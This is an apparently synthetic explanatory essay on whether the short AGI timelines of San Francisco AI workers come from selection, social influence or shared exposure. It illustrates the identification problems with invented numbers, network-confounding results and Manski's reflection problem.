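# Selection or Social Influence: Why AI Workers in San Francisco Expect AGI Soon

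## Short timelines in San Francisco and the competing explanations

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most cognitive work as well as people. Many AI workers in the San Francisco Bay Area think AGI will probably arrive within a few years. People in the field call an estimate of when AGI will arrive a "timeline", and call this belief "short timelines". Most other experts expect AGI to take longer.

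That difference could arise in several ways. People who already expect AGI soon may be more likely to move to the Bay Area and take jobs there. Newcomers may absorb the belief from colleagues and friends. People in the area may also respond independently to the same things, such as AI models that the public has not yet seen or shares in companies whose value depends on AI.

AGI timelines are hard to compare because people disagree about what the term means. In *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Bloomberg, September 2026), Ghaffary described AGI as AI that would match or exceed humans in most tasks, and added that the concept is poorly defined and heavily disputed. Some hold that it already exists. In *Well, That Happened Fast*, the blogger treeofwoe collected two such claims in early 2026. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital declared that AI agents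 able to work through long tasks are "functionally AGI", and a comment article in *Nature* reached a similar conclusion about current systems, using an informal definition close to Ghaffary's. Two people who agree about everything today's systems can do may therefore give different dates for AGI, so a timeline estimate means little without its date and wording.

### The belief in 2026

The most detailed recent figures come from a single company. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the expectations of US adults with those of staff at Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude models. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, Anthropic polled 1,334 of its staff between 9 and 12 August 2026, and the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults between 11 and 23 August. Of the staff, 91% expected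 that AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. On average, staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, while US workers expected 28%. Over half of the staff put the share at 80% or more, compared with 5% of workers.

These are not AGI dates. A system could make one great discovery and still fail at ordinary office work. A system that could do 80% of the work of an engineer, a lawyer and a recruiter would come fairly close to AGI as defined above. Anthropic's staff are also not a representative sample of the Bay Area, because they all work for one firm that sells AI and gains from high expectations of it.

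Newspapers have mostly reported the belief as a warning. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his earlier employer, of racing towards superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability). Ghaffary reported his claim that the people building AI think it could "kill us all by the end of the decade", which others at Anthropic then echoed. Anyone who thinks that could happen must also think that very powerful AI could exist by 2030. But such a warning is a poor guide to when a person expects AGI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI act as people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, as quoted in Digi24's *Motivele pentru care cercetătorii în domeniul AI continuă să construiască sisteme*. Someone could accept that figure and still think that AGI will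 probably take longer than ten years.

Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, a Romanian account of a *New York Times* article, describes the Alignment Research Center, a Berkeley nonprofit with eight employees. Most of them believed they were living through the last months or years in which humans would be the most intelligent beings on Earth.

Timelines shortened further in November 2026, after METR, which measures what AI systems can do, published a report on how quickly AI is speeding up AI research. In *AI #194*, the newsletter writer thezvi observed that many people changed their timelines substantially in response. The baseline forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was now an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. A week later, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that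 experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. Thezvi considered the risk real but thought people had changed their minds too much, although he attributed part of the change to their having updated too little before.

The wider public's expectations were shifting too. When Morning Consult repeated the Nobel question to 7,613 adults in September, 44% expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, up five points in a month. This may be a period effect, meaning a change that happens everywhere at once. A period effect can shorten everyone's timelines, but it doesn't explain why they are shorter in one place than in another.

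### Disagreement within the Bay Area

Conversations elsewhere in the city were different. In *What are they saying about AI at San Francisco Tech Week?*, Ruwitch covered a week of start-up events in October 2026 for the US broadcaster NPR and found founders and investors comparing the moment to a gold rush. They worried about money. Capri Wheaton, who works at an AI start-up studio, wondered whether AI was a bubble and how long the momentum would last. Brian Hoang, a software engineer, thought that coding might be dead as an occupation but that software engineering had "at least a few more years". When Ruwitch asked about rogue AI, the founder Joe McCann answered that people far away get headlines about AI killing everybody, while people in San Francisco can see the interesting work being done, which "you kind of only see when you're in it".

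McCann appealed to inside knowledge and was reassured by it, while Berkeley researchers who are also close to the technology are alarmed. Closeness to the technology does not by itself determine what a person will conclude. However, Ruwitch did not report when these founders expected AGI, and a founder who is not worried may still expect AGI in 2029 and look forward to it. The fear of a bubble fits less easily with a firm belief that AI will soon do most cognitive work.

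In a June 2026 interview that Qureshi summarised, Jasmine Sun, a journalist who reports on San Francisco's AI subcultures, described a fractured scene in which some people are sincerely optimistic for humanity, others think the technology's course is fixed whatever anyone does, others fear ending up in a "permanent underclass", and a few hope to build a worthy successor to humankind. Even inside Anthropic, opinion divides over nearer dates. In *AI #191*, thezvi reported that 58% of staff expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2027, and found it crazy that the figure was so low.

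The AI workers who reach the press are not a random sample. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, published video interviews in autumn 2026 with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, several of whom spoke of human extinction. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade acknowledged that it had approached people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree, and that members of safety teams were over-represented. Resignation letters call for the same caution, because they are good evidence that some insiders hold a view but weak evidence of how many do.

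### Selection, social influence and shared exposure

Selection means that people who already hold a belief are more likely to move to a place, apply for a job there, get it, or stay in it. Suppose Lena, a physics student in Zurich, reads about AI progress in 2022 and concludes that AGI will arrive by 2030. She applies only to AI companies, and one in San Francisco hires her in 2024. Two years later she still says 2030. Her entry belief, i.e., what she thought before she moved, fully explains her current forecast, and living in San Francisco had no effect on it.

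Some real careers roughly fit this pattern. NDTV's *Ex-Google Engineer Warns AI Could Kill Humanity In 10 Years* recounts that Nate Soares left Google in 2014, long before today's models existed, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Employers also select people. According to Digi24, citing *Business Insider*, a company such as Anthropic cannot easily recruit academics by promising them riches, so it tells them that the technology is dangerous and asks them to help make it safe. That pitch will appeal most to people who already take powerful AI seriously. Departures can have the opposite effect, since Coxon left because of what he believed.

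Under social influence, also called contagion, a person's belief changes because of what the people around them believe or say. Imagine Marcus, who joins the same company in 2024 to work on its billing software. He has no particular interest in AGI and, if asked, would guess that it will arrive in 2055. His colleagues talk over lunch about it arriving in 2028, and the people he most admires seem sure of that date. Within a year he says 2029, although he has learned nothing about AI from his own work that he could not have learned elsewhere. He may be conforming, or he may be showing deference, which means adopting someone else's estimate because one trusts their judgement.

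Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), quoting the *Washington Post*, describes how chief executive Dario Amodei's essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks to the whole company have established a "constellation of beliefs" there. Oreskovic (2026), in *Robot cage fights and snorting nanoparticles*, wrote of billboards urging employers to "stop hiring humans" and of a city where what once seemed preposterous has become ordinary. Critics of the Berkeley safety community call it an echo chamber of people who share houses, a building and the same grim predictions. These accounts show that these ideas are widespread, but they don't show whether exposure changed anybody's mind, because people who already agreed would hear the same talks and read the same billboards.

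Shared exposure looks like social influence because many people in one place come to think alike, but they do so because they meet the same evidence or incentives, not because they copy each other. For example, an engineer named Aisha might expect AGI around 2045 until her company gives her an unreleased model to test. In an afternoon, the model finishes a task for which she had set aside two weeks. She revises her estimate to 2030 that evening, before speaking to anyone, and an engineer on another floor does the same.

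There is decent evidence that AI workers use different tools from everyone else. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, relaying *Business Insider*, points out that Anthropic's staff have larger budgets for AI use and often try models before their release, while more of the general workforce does manual or service work. Sacher and colleagues found that 59% of staff say a task suited to AI takes them a quarter of the time or less with its help, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. Members of the public who use AI more also expect more of it. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, the share expecting AI to manage at least seven of eight listed tasks by 2030 was 28% among adults who had never tried such tools, 56% among regular users at work and 96% among Anthropic's staff. This pattern would appear if using AI raised people's expectations,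 but also if people with high hopes for AI were quicker to take it up.

One result from the same survey counts against a simple version of the privileged-access explanation. Staff and the public largely agree about what AI can do today. About a quarter of each group think a current system could design, run and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. They disagree about how fast AI will improve. TecnoAndroid argues that if privileged access explained this gap, the two groups should also disagree about current abilities. The argument has force, but people who have used several generations of models in close succession may have learned more about the speed of improvement than about what current models can do. Such experience would lead the groups to disagree about 2030 even though they agree about current systems.

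Shared exposure also includes incentives, which have little to do with evidence. The Week's *Anthropic* reports that nearly all of the company's 5,300 employees became millionaires with its stock market listing in November 2026. Staff answered the August survey before the listing, though many could anticipate it. Owning shares whose price depends on rapid progress gives a person a reason to find rapid progress plausible. It is harder to explain why shareholders would talk about extinction just before a listing, which baffled Wall Street. Brad Gerstner, whose firm has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, dismissed the fears as nonsense, so a financial stake does not lead everyone to the same view.

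The explanations can all be true of one person. Mike Winer gave up a promising career in physics and moved to California in 2024 to join the Alignment Research Center. Antena 3 reports that fear of AI catastrophe brought him there, which is an example of selection. He then worked among gifted colleagues, most of whom had reached the same conclusions. He also told visiting mathematicians that AI was advancing much faster than he had thought. If he estimated today when AGI will arrive, his answer would reflect his original fear, his colleagues' views and the pace of progress, and a single survey of people like him can't show how much each contributed.

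### The cause of a belief and its truth

Outsiders already act on what these workers believe. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies signed a petition for a mechanism to slow AI development. Within days of Coxon's resignation, members of Congress from both parties were calling for action. How much weight legislators and others should give the workers' belief depends in part on how the workers came to hold it.

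A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the reason for the engineers' agreement affects what an outsider should conclude from it. Suppose that an outsider gives short timelines a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, and then meets ten Bay Area engineers who all believe in them. Suppose also that each engineer examined separate evidence and was twice as likely to become convinced if AGI is near as if it is not. Each engineer's belief then doubles the odds, so ten multiply them by 1,024, and the outsider should end up at about 99%. If instead one engineer examined the evidence and the other nine adopted her opinion, the odds double only once, and the outsider should end up at about 18%. If their employers hired only people who already held the belief, the outsider would have met ten believers whether or not AGI was near, and the estimate should stay at 10%.

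How much shared exposure should count as evidence depends on what people were exposed to. Ten engineers who saw the same unreleased model supply only one piece of evidence, but it may be strong evidence that an outsider can't get any other way. They would supply none if they were hopeful only because they owned shares. Real cases are less clear-cut. Lena may have had excellent reasons in 2022, in which case the outsider should look at her reasons instead of counting how many people share them, and Marcus may have been wise to trust his colleagues.

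The outsider's estimate does not fall below its starting point of 10% in any of these cases. Someone who had already gone up to 60% because the engineers agreed, and then learned that the company hires only believers, should come back down. This corrects for having given the engineers' agreement too much weight, and is not evidence that AGI is far away. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to infer that a belief is false from how people came by it. The engineers' histories could in principle explain why they expect AGI soon, but whether they are right depends on AI systems and how fast they will improve.

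The reasons people expect AGI soon do not settle whether they are right. Critics who call Berkeley an echo chamber may have correctly explained the forecasts made there, but those forecasts could still prove correct. Antena 3 reports that, in Winer's experience, the people who understand the technology best are the most frightened. If their understanding causes the fear, that would give outsiders a reason to listen, but it would not prove the fear justified. Sceptics have often dismissed dire predictions from technology leaders as marketing, which is harder to argue of Soares, who says that he has not paid into his retirement account for a decade. IBTimes UK's *Former Google Engineer Believes AI Could Wipe Out Humanity Within 10 Years* notes that his choice is evidence of how strongly he is convinced, but does not prove his prediction right.

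Testing the forecasts may take longer than people on either side expect. Thezvi warned in November 2026 against treating talk of AGI in 2027 as an assurance, and also against declaring the forecasters discredited if 2027 passes without it. A year without AGI would count heavily against someone who had been nearly certain of it, but only slightly against someone who had given it a 20% chance.

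## Why a snapshot of beliefs cannot separate selection from influence

Suppose a polling firm asks 1,000 AI workers on the same day whether AGI will probably arrive by 2030. Of the 200 who work in San Francisco, 120 (60%) say yes. Of the 800 who work elsewhere, 180 (22.5%) say yes. At least three different histories could have produced this gap of 37.5 percentage points.

In World A, 300 of the 1,000 workers expected AGI by 2030 before anyone moved. Of these, 120 moved to San Francisco, along with 80 people who did not expect it, and nobody has changed their mind since.

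In World B, 225 of the 1,000 people held the belief at the start. The 200 who moved were a random sample, so 45 of them held it when they arrived, the same 22.5% as among those who stayed. Their new colleagues then persuaded 75 of the other 155.

World C starts the same as World B, and 75 of the newcomers again change their minds. But each does so after testing an unreleased AI model, without knowing what anyone else thinks.

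| | World A: selection | World B: social influence | World C: shared exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believers among the 200 before they moved | 120 | 45 | 45 |
| Converted by colleagues | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| Converted alone by unreleased models | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| Believers in San Francisco on the survey day | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Believers elsewhere on the survey day | 180 | 180 | 180 |

The survey supplies only the last two rows, which are the same in every world. The 120 believers in San Francisco either arrived with the belief or acquired it there, and the total doesn't show how many did each. Selection could therefore account for all, some or none of the gap. In a mixed history, 80 people might have arrived as believers, 25 might have followed their colleagues and 15 might have changed their minds after testing a model. Some people may also have given up the belief since they arrived, which adds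 another unknown.

A larger survey would not help. In a 2006 lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, the economist Charles Manski distinguished statistical problems, which arise because a small sample may differ by chance from the population, from identification problems, which limit what a researcher could conclude even from a sample of unlimited size. The invented survey covers all 1,000 workers, so it has no sampling error, but it still does not identify the effect of living in San Francisco.

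Real surveys also have sampling error, and *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (Ogburn, 2017) explains why it is larger among people who know each other. Their answers are correlated, so each extra respondent adds less information than a stranger would. By Ogburn's formula, if the beliefs of any two of the 200 San Francisco workers had a correlation of 0.05, their answers would estimate the average about as precisely as answers from 18 unconnected people.

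Entry beliefs would separate World A from the other two. If the firm had also surveyed all 1,000 workers before anyone moved, it would have found 120 believers among the workers who later moved to San Francisco in World A, and 45 in Worlds B and C. It would also have found that the share of believers elsewhere stayed at 22.5%, which would have ruled out a period effect.

But Worlds B and C would still look the same. In both, 45 of the 200 arrived with the belief and 120 hold it now. The earlier survey would show that 75 people changed their minds in San Francisco but not why, and the reason affects how much their agreement should count as evidence.

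### Friends who already agree

A researcher could go beyond a snapshot by recording who is friends with whom and what each person believes in two successive years. If beliefs spread between friends, workers whose friends already have short timelines should adopt them more often than workers whose friends don't. But *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) showed that homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties with each other, can produce the same pattern, so the pattern is not enough to establish influence.

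Their proof uses a causal graph, which is a diagram where an arrow from one thing to another means that the first affects the second. Take two engineers, Nina and Omar. Each has a latent trait, an unmeasured characteristic such as general optimism about technology. Shalizi and Thomas label the trait X, the tie between two people A, and the outcome (here, the belief) Y. The graph contains these arrows:

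- from each person's trait X to the friendship A, because people with similar traits are more likely to become friends;
- from each person's trait X to that person's own belief Y in every year, because optimists are readier to expect AGI soon;
- from each person's belief last year to the same person's belief this year;
- from Omar's belief last year to Nina's belief this year, but only if they are friends.

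The last arrow is social influence, and the researcher wants to know how strong it is. The trouble is that a second route connects the same two beliefs:

Omar's belief last year ← Omar's trait → friendship ← Nina's trait → Nina's belief this year

If Omar expected AGI soon last year, he is probably an optimist. His friend Nina is then probably one too, and optimists are more likely to arrive at short timelines. So Omar's belief predicts Nina's even if he has never mentioned AGI to her. Statisticians call this kind of link a confounding path. The friendship in the middle of the path is a "collider", a common effect of Omar's optimism and Nina's. If we picked two engineers at random, one's optimism would not predict the other's. Among friends it does, and a study of how beliefs spread between friends has to look at friends.

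Controlling for past beliefs does not solve this problem. Even if the researcher compares only people who had the same belief last year, later differences between them need not come from their friends. Suppose there are 1,000 engineers, half of them optimists, and each has one friend. Optimists' friends are always optimists, and the others' friends never are. In 2025, 60% of the optimists and 20% of the others have short timelines. Over the next year, 50% of the remaining optimists and 10% of the remaining non-optimists adopt short timelines, regardless of what their friends believe.

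There are 600 doubters in 2025. Of the 200 who have a friend with short timelines, 68 (34%) convert. Of the 400 whose friend also doubts, 72 (18%) convert. Doubters with believing friends are almost twice as likely to convert, although nobody influenced anybody. The friend's belief is evidence of the doubter's own hidden trait, because 60% of the doubters with believing friends are optimists, compared with 20% of the rest. Comparing only doubters doesn't remove this evidence, since optimism still affects people's beliefs after 2025. *Sensitivity Bounds and Conservative Inference for Contagion under Latent Homophily* (Clark, 2026) makes the same general point that fixed latent traits can still affect current outcomes after a researcher has controlled for earlier ones.

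Ogburn gives the example of two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because injuries have stopped them both from running. Pat gains weight within months, and Lee gains weight later in the year. Anyone who saw only the friendship and the weights would think that Pat's weight gain had caused Lee's.

Shalizi and Thomas found that the confounding path also remains if friendships or traits change over time, if the researcher adds a third person to the graph, or if all the relationships are linear. She can close the path by measuring either the part of the trait that affects beliefs or the part that affects who becomes friends with whom. If she measured the part that affects beliefs in the example above, she would compare optimists with optimists and find that 50% of the doubters convert regardless of what their friends believe.

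In practice it is hard to know whether a study has measured enough traits. Aral and colleagues matched users of an instant-messaging service on 46 characteristics, but Shalizi and Thomas object that a trait outside those 46 could still explain part of what looks like contagion. For AI workers, the relevant traits might include optimism, a tendency to extrapolate trends, age, religious background and dozens of others. No statistical test can show that such a list is complete, so researchers have to argue that it is from what they know about the people.

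The graph also leaves out World C. Shalizi and Thomas mention common external causes at the start of their paper, where two friends jump off the same bridge because it is collapsing, but the graph includes no such cause. Ogburn treats shared environment as a separate source of confounding. In her example, two students move to a neighbourhood where fast-food restaurants then replace the grocery shop and the gym, and one gains weight a few months before the other. Two engineers might likewise get access to the same unreleased model in March, and one might test it that week while the other waits until May. Their beliefs would change one after the other, as if the first had persuaded the second. Ogburn thinks that adding a term for each community to the analysis can be a good solution if the researcher knows where the communities begin and end. That might work for companies, but less well for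 the group chats and shared houses through which news of a model also travels.

### Two simulations

Some researchers hoped to detect influence by looking at one-sided friendships. Suppose a junior engineer names a well-known researcher as a friend, but he does not name her. Any influence should then run mostly from him to her. A shared trait seems to have no such direction, because if she resembles him then he resembles her. So if his past belief predicts her current belief better than hers predicts his, we seem to have found influence. Christakis and Fowler used this argument in a 2007 study of obesity among friends.

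Shalizi and Thomas tested the argument on simulated people who could not influence each other. Each of 400 people had a hidden trait, a number between 0 and 1. People with similar numbers were more likely to know each other, and each person named one friend, preferring acquaintances whose numbers were near the middle. Each person's starting outcome depended non-linearly on the trait. The outcome then rose in two steps, by more for people with higher numbers. Shalizi and Thomas used a regression to predict each person's final outcome from their own earlier outcome and the earlier outcomes of the friend they had named and of anyone who had named them. They repeated this 5,000 times, with a new network each time.

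Since there was no influence, the coefficient for the named friend's most recent outcome should have been negative in about half of the runs, but it was negative in 4,010 of them. The coefficients for the two directions of friendship also differed, and the difference had the same sign in about 77% of runs. A mostly negative coefficient looks more like people moving away from their friends than like people copying them, so I put more weight on the false asymmetry than on the false influence. The asymmetry alone defeats the argument from one-sided friendships. Shalizi and Thomas say that they did not choose their settings to make the effect large, and that controlling for more past outcomes shrank the imbalance without removing it.

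The false asymmetry requires two conditions. The people named must differ in the hidden trait from those who name them, and the trait's effect on the outcome must depend on how much of the trait a person already has. Both seem plausible in San Francisco. Junior staff might name prominent researchers who are unusually willing to extrapolate trends, and a small increase in that willingness might shorten a sceptic's timelines a lot and an enthusiast's hardly at all. A survey could then find that prominent people's beliefs predict those of junior staff better than the reverse, which many observers would call deference, perhaps wrongly.

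The second simulation produces the opposite mistake, in which copying looks like an effect of people's traits. Everyone belonged to one of two types, and most ties were between people of the same type. A fair coin flip gave each person one of two initial choices. At every step, a randomly chosen person looked at a random neighbour and nearly always copied the neighbour's choice, but very occasionally took the opposite one. Type had no effect on choice, yet after 3,000 steps one of the choices had become visibly associated with one of the types. When Shalizi and Thomas regressed choices on types, as a survey researcher might, they found statistically significant links at several points, and the link changed direction during a single run. In a comparison network where ties ignored type, the links between type and choice were much weaker.

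Suppose half of San Francisco's AI workers trained as physicists and half came from business, and each group mostly socialises among itself. Short timelines might catch on among the physicists by chance and then spread through copying. If we could run history again, the business people might be the ones with short timelines instead. But a survey would show only that physicists expect AGI sooner, and people would naturally conclude that training in physics leads to short timelines, or that the city attracts people disposed to believe in them.

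Comparing separate communities is a partial check on this, because there is no reason for chance copying to produce a link in the same direction in each one. If physicists expected AGI sooner than business people in San Francisco, London and Beijing, copying would be a weaker explanation, although physicists in the three cities may well read each other's work. Evidence from one city at one time doesn't allow this comparison.

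### The reflection problem

Friendship data are rare. Surveys more often record which company or city a person works in, and researchers then compare each person with the average of the group. Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, examined whether a researcher who observes only how people behave can tell if a group's average behaviour affects its members. In a later paper, *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions* (2000), he distinguished three reasons why people in the same group tend to behave alike:

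- Endogenous effects: a person's behaviour varies with the behaviour of the group. An engineer's timelines shorten because her colleagues have short timelines.
- Contextual effects: a person's behaviour varies with the background characteristics of the group. Her timelines shorten because many of her colleagues have trained large models and she learns from working beside them, whatever dates they themselves would give.
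- Correlated effects: people in the group behave alike because they have similar characteristics or face a similar environment. This covers both an employer who hires only believers and a team whose members all test the same unreleased model.

A simple formula shows why the endogenous and contextual effects are hard to separate. Let y be the chance, in percentage points, that an engineer gives to AGI by 2030. Let m be the average of y across her team, and let q be the share of the team who have trained a large model. Let z be 1 if she has trained one herself and 0 if not. Then suppose that

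y = a + b·m + c·q + d·z

Here b is the endogenous effect, c is the contextual effect, d is the effect of her own experience and a is a constant. The formula leaves out correlated effects, which only makes the researcher's task easier.

The problem is that m is itself the average of everyone's y. If we average the formula over the whole team, z averages to q, and we get m = a + b·m + c·q + d·q. Solving for m gives m = (a + (c + d)·q) / (1 − b). Putting this back into the first formula gives

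y = a/(1 − b) + [(c + b·d)/(1 − b)]·q + d·z

Data on any number of engineers can reveal at most three numbers here, the constant and the multipliers on q and z, but there are four unknowns. If b = 0.5, c = 0, a = 5 and d = 20, colleagues' beliefs matter and their experience does not, and the formula becomes y = 10 + 20q + 20z. If b = 0, c = 20, a = 10 and d = 20, colleagues' experience matters and their beliefs do not, but the formula is the same. In both cases, in a team where half the members have trained large models, those members give AGI by 2030 a 40% chance and the others give it 20%.

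The two cases would respond differently to new evidence. Suppose the company shows half the team results that would by themselves lower a person's estimate by 10 points. If colleagues' beliefs don't matter, that half drops by 10 points and the other half doesn't change. If b = 0.5, each person's drop lowers the others' estimates too, until those who saw the results have dropped by 15 points and those who didn't have dropped by 5.

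Manski named this the reflection problem because it resembles watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same time. Someone who knew nothing about optics could watch for years without learning whether the image causes the person's movements or reflects them.

Correlated effects also make social influence hard to identify. In a 1991 working paper, Manski showed that even a model with no contextual effects fails to identify the group's influence when the characteristics that affect people directly are unrelated to the groups they belong to, or when one completely determines the other. He concluded that the two must be "moderately" related. If nearly everyone who has trained a frontier model works in San Francisco, a survey has few people to compare who differ in experience but not in place.

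This assumes that the researcher knows which group matters, but an AI worker's real reference group might be a team, a company, a shared house or an online forum. If she picks the wrong group, her results can still suggest influence. Suppose she takes the 1,000 workers and predicts each one's belief from the average belief in their city or region. The average is 37.5 points higher in San Francisco than elsewhere, and so is an individual's chance of holding the belief. The coefficient is therefore 1, even in World A, where nobody influenced anybody. Grouping people by month of birth would also give a coefficient of 1, as long as the averages differed. Manski concluded that when outcomes are the only evidence, a researcher who believes in influence within some group can't be proved wrong.

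Even clear evidence of an endogenous effect would not show whether people were conforming to fit in or deferring to those who seem to know more. Manski pointed out that new information can weaken deference but should have no effect on conformity.

### What extra assumptions can achieve

Researchers' methods for making progress all require assumptions that the data can't fully check. Manski recommends starting with what the data show on their own, usually a range rather than a single number, and then adding assumptions one at a time. Under his "law of decreasing credibility", stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible.

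In the three worlds, if nobody in San Francisco gave up the belief, the number who converted there could be anything from 0 to 120, based on the survey alone. If we also assume that beliefs elsewhere have not changed, and that the people who moved were at least as likely to hold the belief as those who stayed away, then at least 45 of the 200 arrived as believers, so at most 75 converted. This narrows the range, but someone could dispute the assumption about who moved, because San Francisco may at first have attracted people who came for the money and had no view about AGI.

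Clark's method puts bounds on influence between connected people. It starts by dividing a person's chance of some outcome if a friend already had it by their chance if the friend did not. In the example of the 600 doubters, this ratio is 34% to 18%, or about 1.9. The researcher then divides the ratio by the largest factor by which she thinks a hidden trait could have inflated it. If she chooses 1.5, at least 1.26 remains, and she concludes that there was some influence. She would be wrong in this example, because the trait produced the whole ratio. If she chose 2, the lower limit would fall below 1 and she could no longer claim to have found influence.

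Clark applied the method to the US House of Representatives, which rejected a bank bailout on 29 September 2008 and passed an amended version four days later, after 58 members switched from no to yes. Votes seemed to spread between connected members. That conclusion held if Clark allowed for mild latent homophily, but not if it was moderate or strong. The method also assumes that the hidden trait stays fixed between the two dates. If some San Francisco workers gained access to a powerful new model between two surveys and the researcher did not know, the bounds would not cover the resulting error.

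Researchers can also try to infer the hidden traits from the network. If similar people become friends, the network should contain clusters of them, and a person's cluster can stand in for the unmeasured trait. Shalizi and Thomas suggested this in 2010 but warned that it would generally not remove all of the confounding. Shalizi and McFowland (2016), in *Estimating Causal Peer Influence in Homophilous Social Networks by Inferring Latent Locations*, proved that it can work for certain kinds of network. In one kind, people belong to a fixed number of communities, and the chance of a tie between two people depends only on their communities. As such a network grows, the probability of putting anyone in the wrong community shrinks exponentially, and controlling for the estimated communities then gives sound estimates of influence.

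The conditions are hard to meet. A person's place in the network must capture every trait that affects who connects with whom, other lasting traits that affect beliefs must be unrelated to that place, and ties must not change during the study. San Francisco may violate the last condition in a way that matters, since people there change jobs, housemates and friends partly because of what they believe about AI.

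Um (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Estimate Causal Peer Influence*, accounts for uncertainty about people's inferred places in the network and applies the method to teachers who seek advice from one another, a setting fairly close to engineers discussing forecasts. *Estimating peer effects in noisy, low-rank networks via network smoothing* (2026) presents two versions of influence. In one, influence travels along actual ties, and in the other, it depends on how likely two people are to connect. Both versions still require a model of how the network formed. The second may suit a city where people absorb opinions at parties and from strangers as well as from friends.

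Researchers can sometimes get around the reflection problem by assuming that people respond to what their group believed some time ago, or that they respond to the group's average in a particular non-linear way. Manski accepts that either assumption can work if the researcher already knows the right delay or curve. Cohen-Cole (2004) showed that the problem can also disappear when people care about more than one group, for example their own company and a rival one. *Peer effect analysis with latent processes* (2025) uses the order in which people adopt a belief to separate influence from people's own rates of adopting, but finds that this fails, without further information, in a group where everyone is connected to everyone else. Once the first person has adopted the belief, everybody is exposed to it, and nobody remains who could show how quickly people convert on their own. This would be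 a problem in a start-up of fifteen people who share one room, but less so across many separate offices or in a large network where most people don't know each other.

Shalizi and Thomas also proposed a test that ignores friendships. The researcher randomly divides everyone into two halves and checks whether last year's beliefs in one half help predict this year's beliefs in the other, after controlling for the second half's own past beliefs. She averages the results over many random divisions. Because she never selects pairs of friends, she avoids the confounding that selecting them would introduce, and under the assumptions of their graph any remaining predictive power must come from influence. They admit that the test may be too weak to be practical. It also fails if one person's hidden trait directly affects another person's belief.

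Random assignment is more powerful. If a company placed new hires in teams by lottery, their optimism could not affect whom they worked with. The company could then fairly compare newcomers on teams with short timelines with newcomers on other teams. But the lottery would not separate World B from World C if the teams with short timelines were also the ones that tested unreleased models. It also would not show whether newcomers responded to their colleagues' beliefs or to their own experience. To learn that, the company would have to vary what people see separately from whom they work with.

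## How hiring, quitting and deference can produce a shared belief

In *The People Make the Place*, the psychologist Benjamin Schneider (1987) argued that attraction, selection and attrition explain much of why organisations differ. People apply where they expect to find others like themselves, managers hire those who seem to fit, and those who turn out not to fit leave. Over time the staff become more alike than the population they came from, even if nobody changes.

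Moderate differences in who applies, who is hired and who stays can leave a lab where most staff expect AGI soon, even if no interviewer asks about it. Suppose that 20% of qualified engineers think AGI will probably arrive by 2030, so there is one believer for every four doubters. Suppose also that believers are twice as likely to apply to an AI lab, twice as likely to get and accept an offer, and one and a half times as likely to still be there three years later. Multiplying 1/4 by 2, by 2 and by 1.5 gives 1.5 believers for every doubter, so 60% of the lab's staff hold the belief.

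Schneider's account concerns personality and interests, and the evidence for it is mostly about personality. In 1998 he and three colleagues compared about 13,000 managers in 142 organisations and found that managers within an organisation resembled each other in personality more than chance would predict. Personality changes slowly, so sorting is a natural explanation. Beliefs about AGI can change quickly, so agreement among a lab's staff is weaker evidence that they were alike when they arrived.

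Sorting between neighbouring companies also can't explain a belief shared across the whole area. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI to start the company in 2021. Moves like theirs can make two San Francisco companies less alike, but they don't change the city's average level of belief. For sorting to raise it, believers have to come from elsewhere or doubters have to leave.

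### Agreement without conformity

The economist Eric Van den Steen (2010), in *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)*, modelled the same process for beliefs. People in his model start with different opinions about which course of action will succeed. Each wants the firm to make the decisions he or she thinks are right, and none of them cares about fitting in. Screening, self-sorting and joint learning still bring them into agreement.

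Screening can lead managers to hire people who share their beliefs. Suppose a manager at an AI lab is hiring someone who will choose between two projects. She thinks a larger training run has an 80% chance of success and a specialised product has a 30% chance. A candidate who agrees with her will choose the training run, while an equally skilled candidate with the opposite opinion will choose the product. She hires the first candidate and sincerely believes she hired him for his good judgement. His opinion would matter much less if she made every decision herself, so the model predicts more agreement in firms where employees make important decisions on their own, such as research labs.

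Candidates sort themselves, since they too expect better results where people share their opinions. Pay in shares strengthens this sorting. Suppose a lab offers shares worth $1 million today and a bank offers $1 million in cash. A candidate who expects AGI by 2030 may think the shares will be worth $5 million and join the lab. One who thinks AI is a bubble may expect them to fall to $300,000 and join the bank.

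Joint learning happens after people arrive. Colleagues see the same results, so their beliefs converge even without discussion. Suppose one recruit gives AGI by 2030 a 10% chance and another gives it 50%. Both then see internal results that are 20 times as likely if AGI will arrive by then as if it won't. Their estimates rise to 69% and 95%, and the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 26. If the results were 100 times as likely, the estimates would rise to 92% and 99%, a gap of 7 points.

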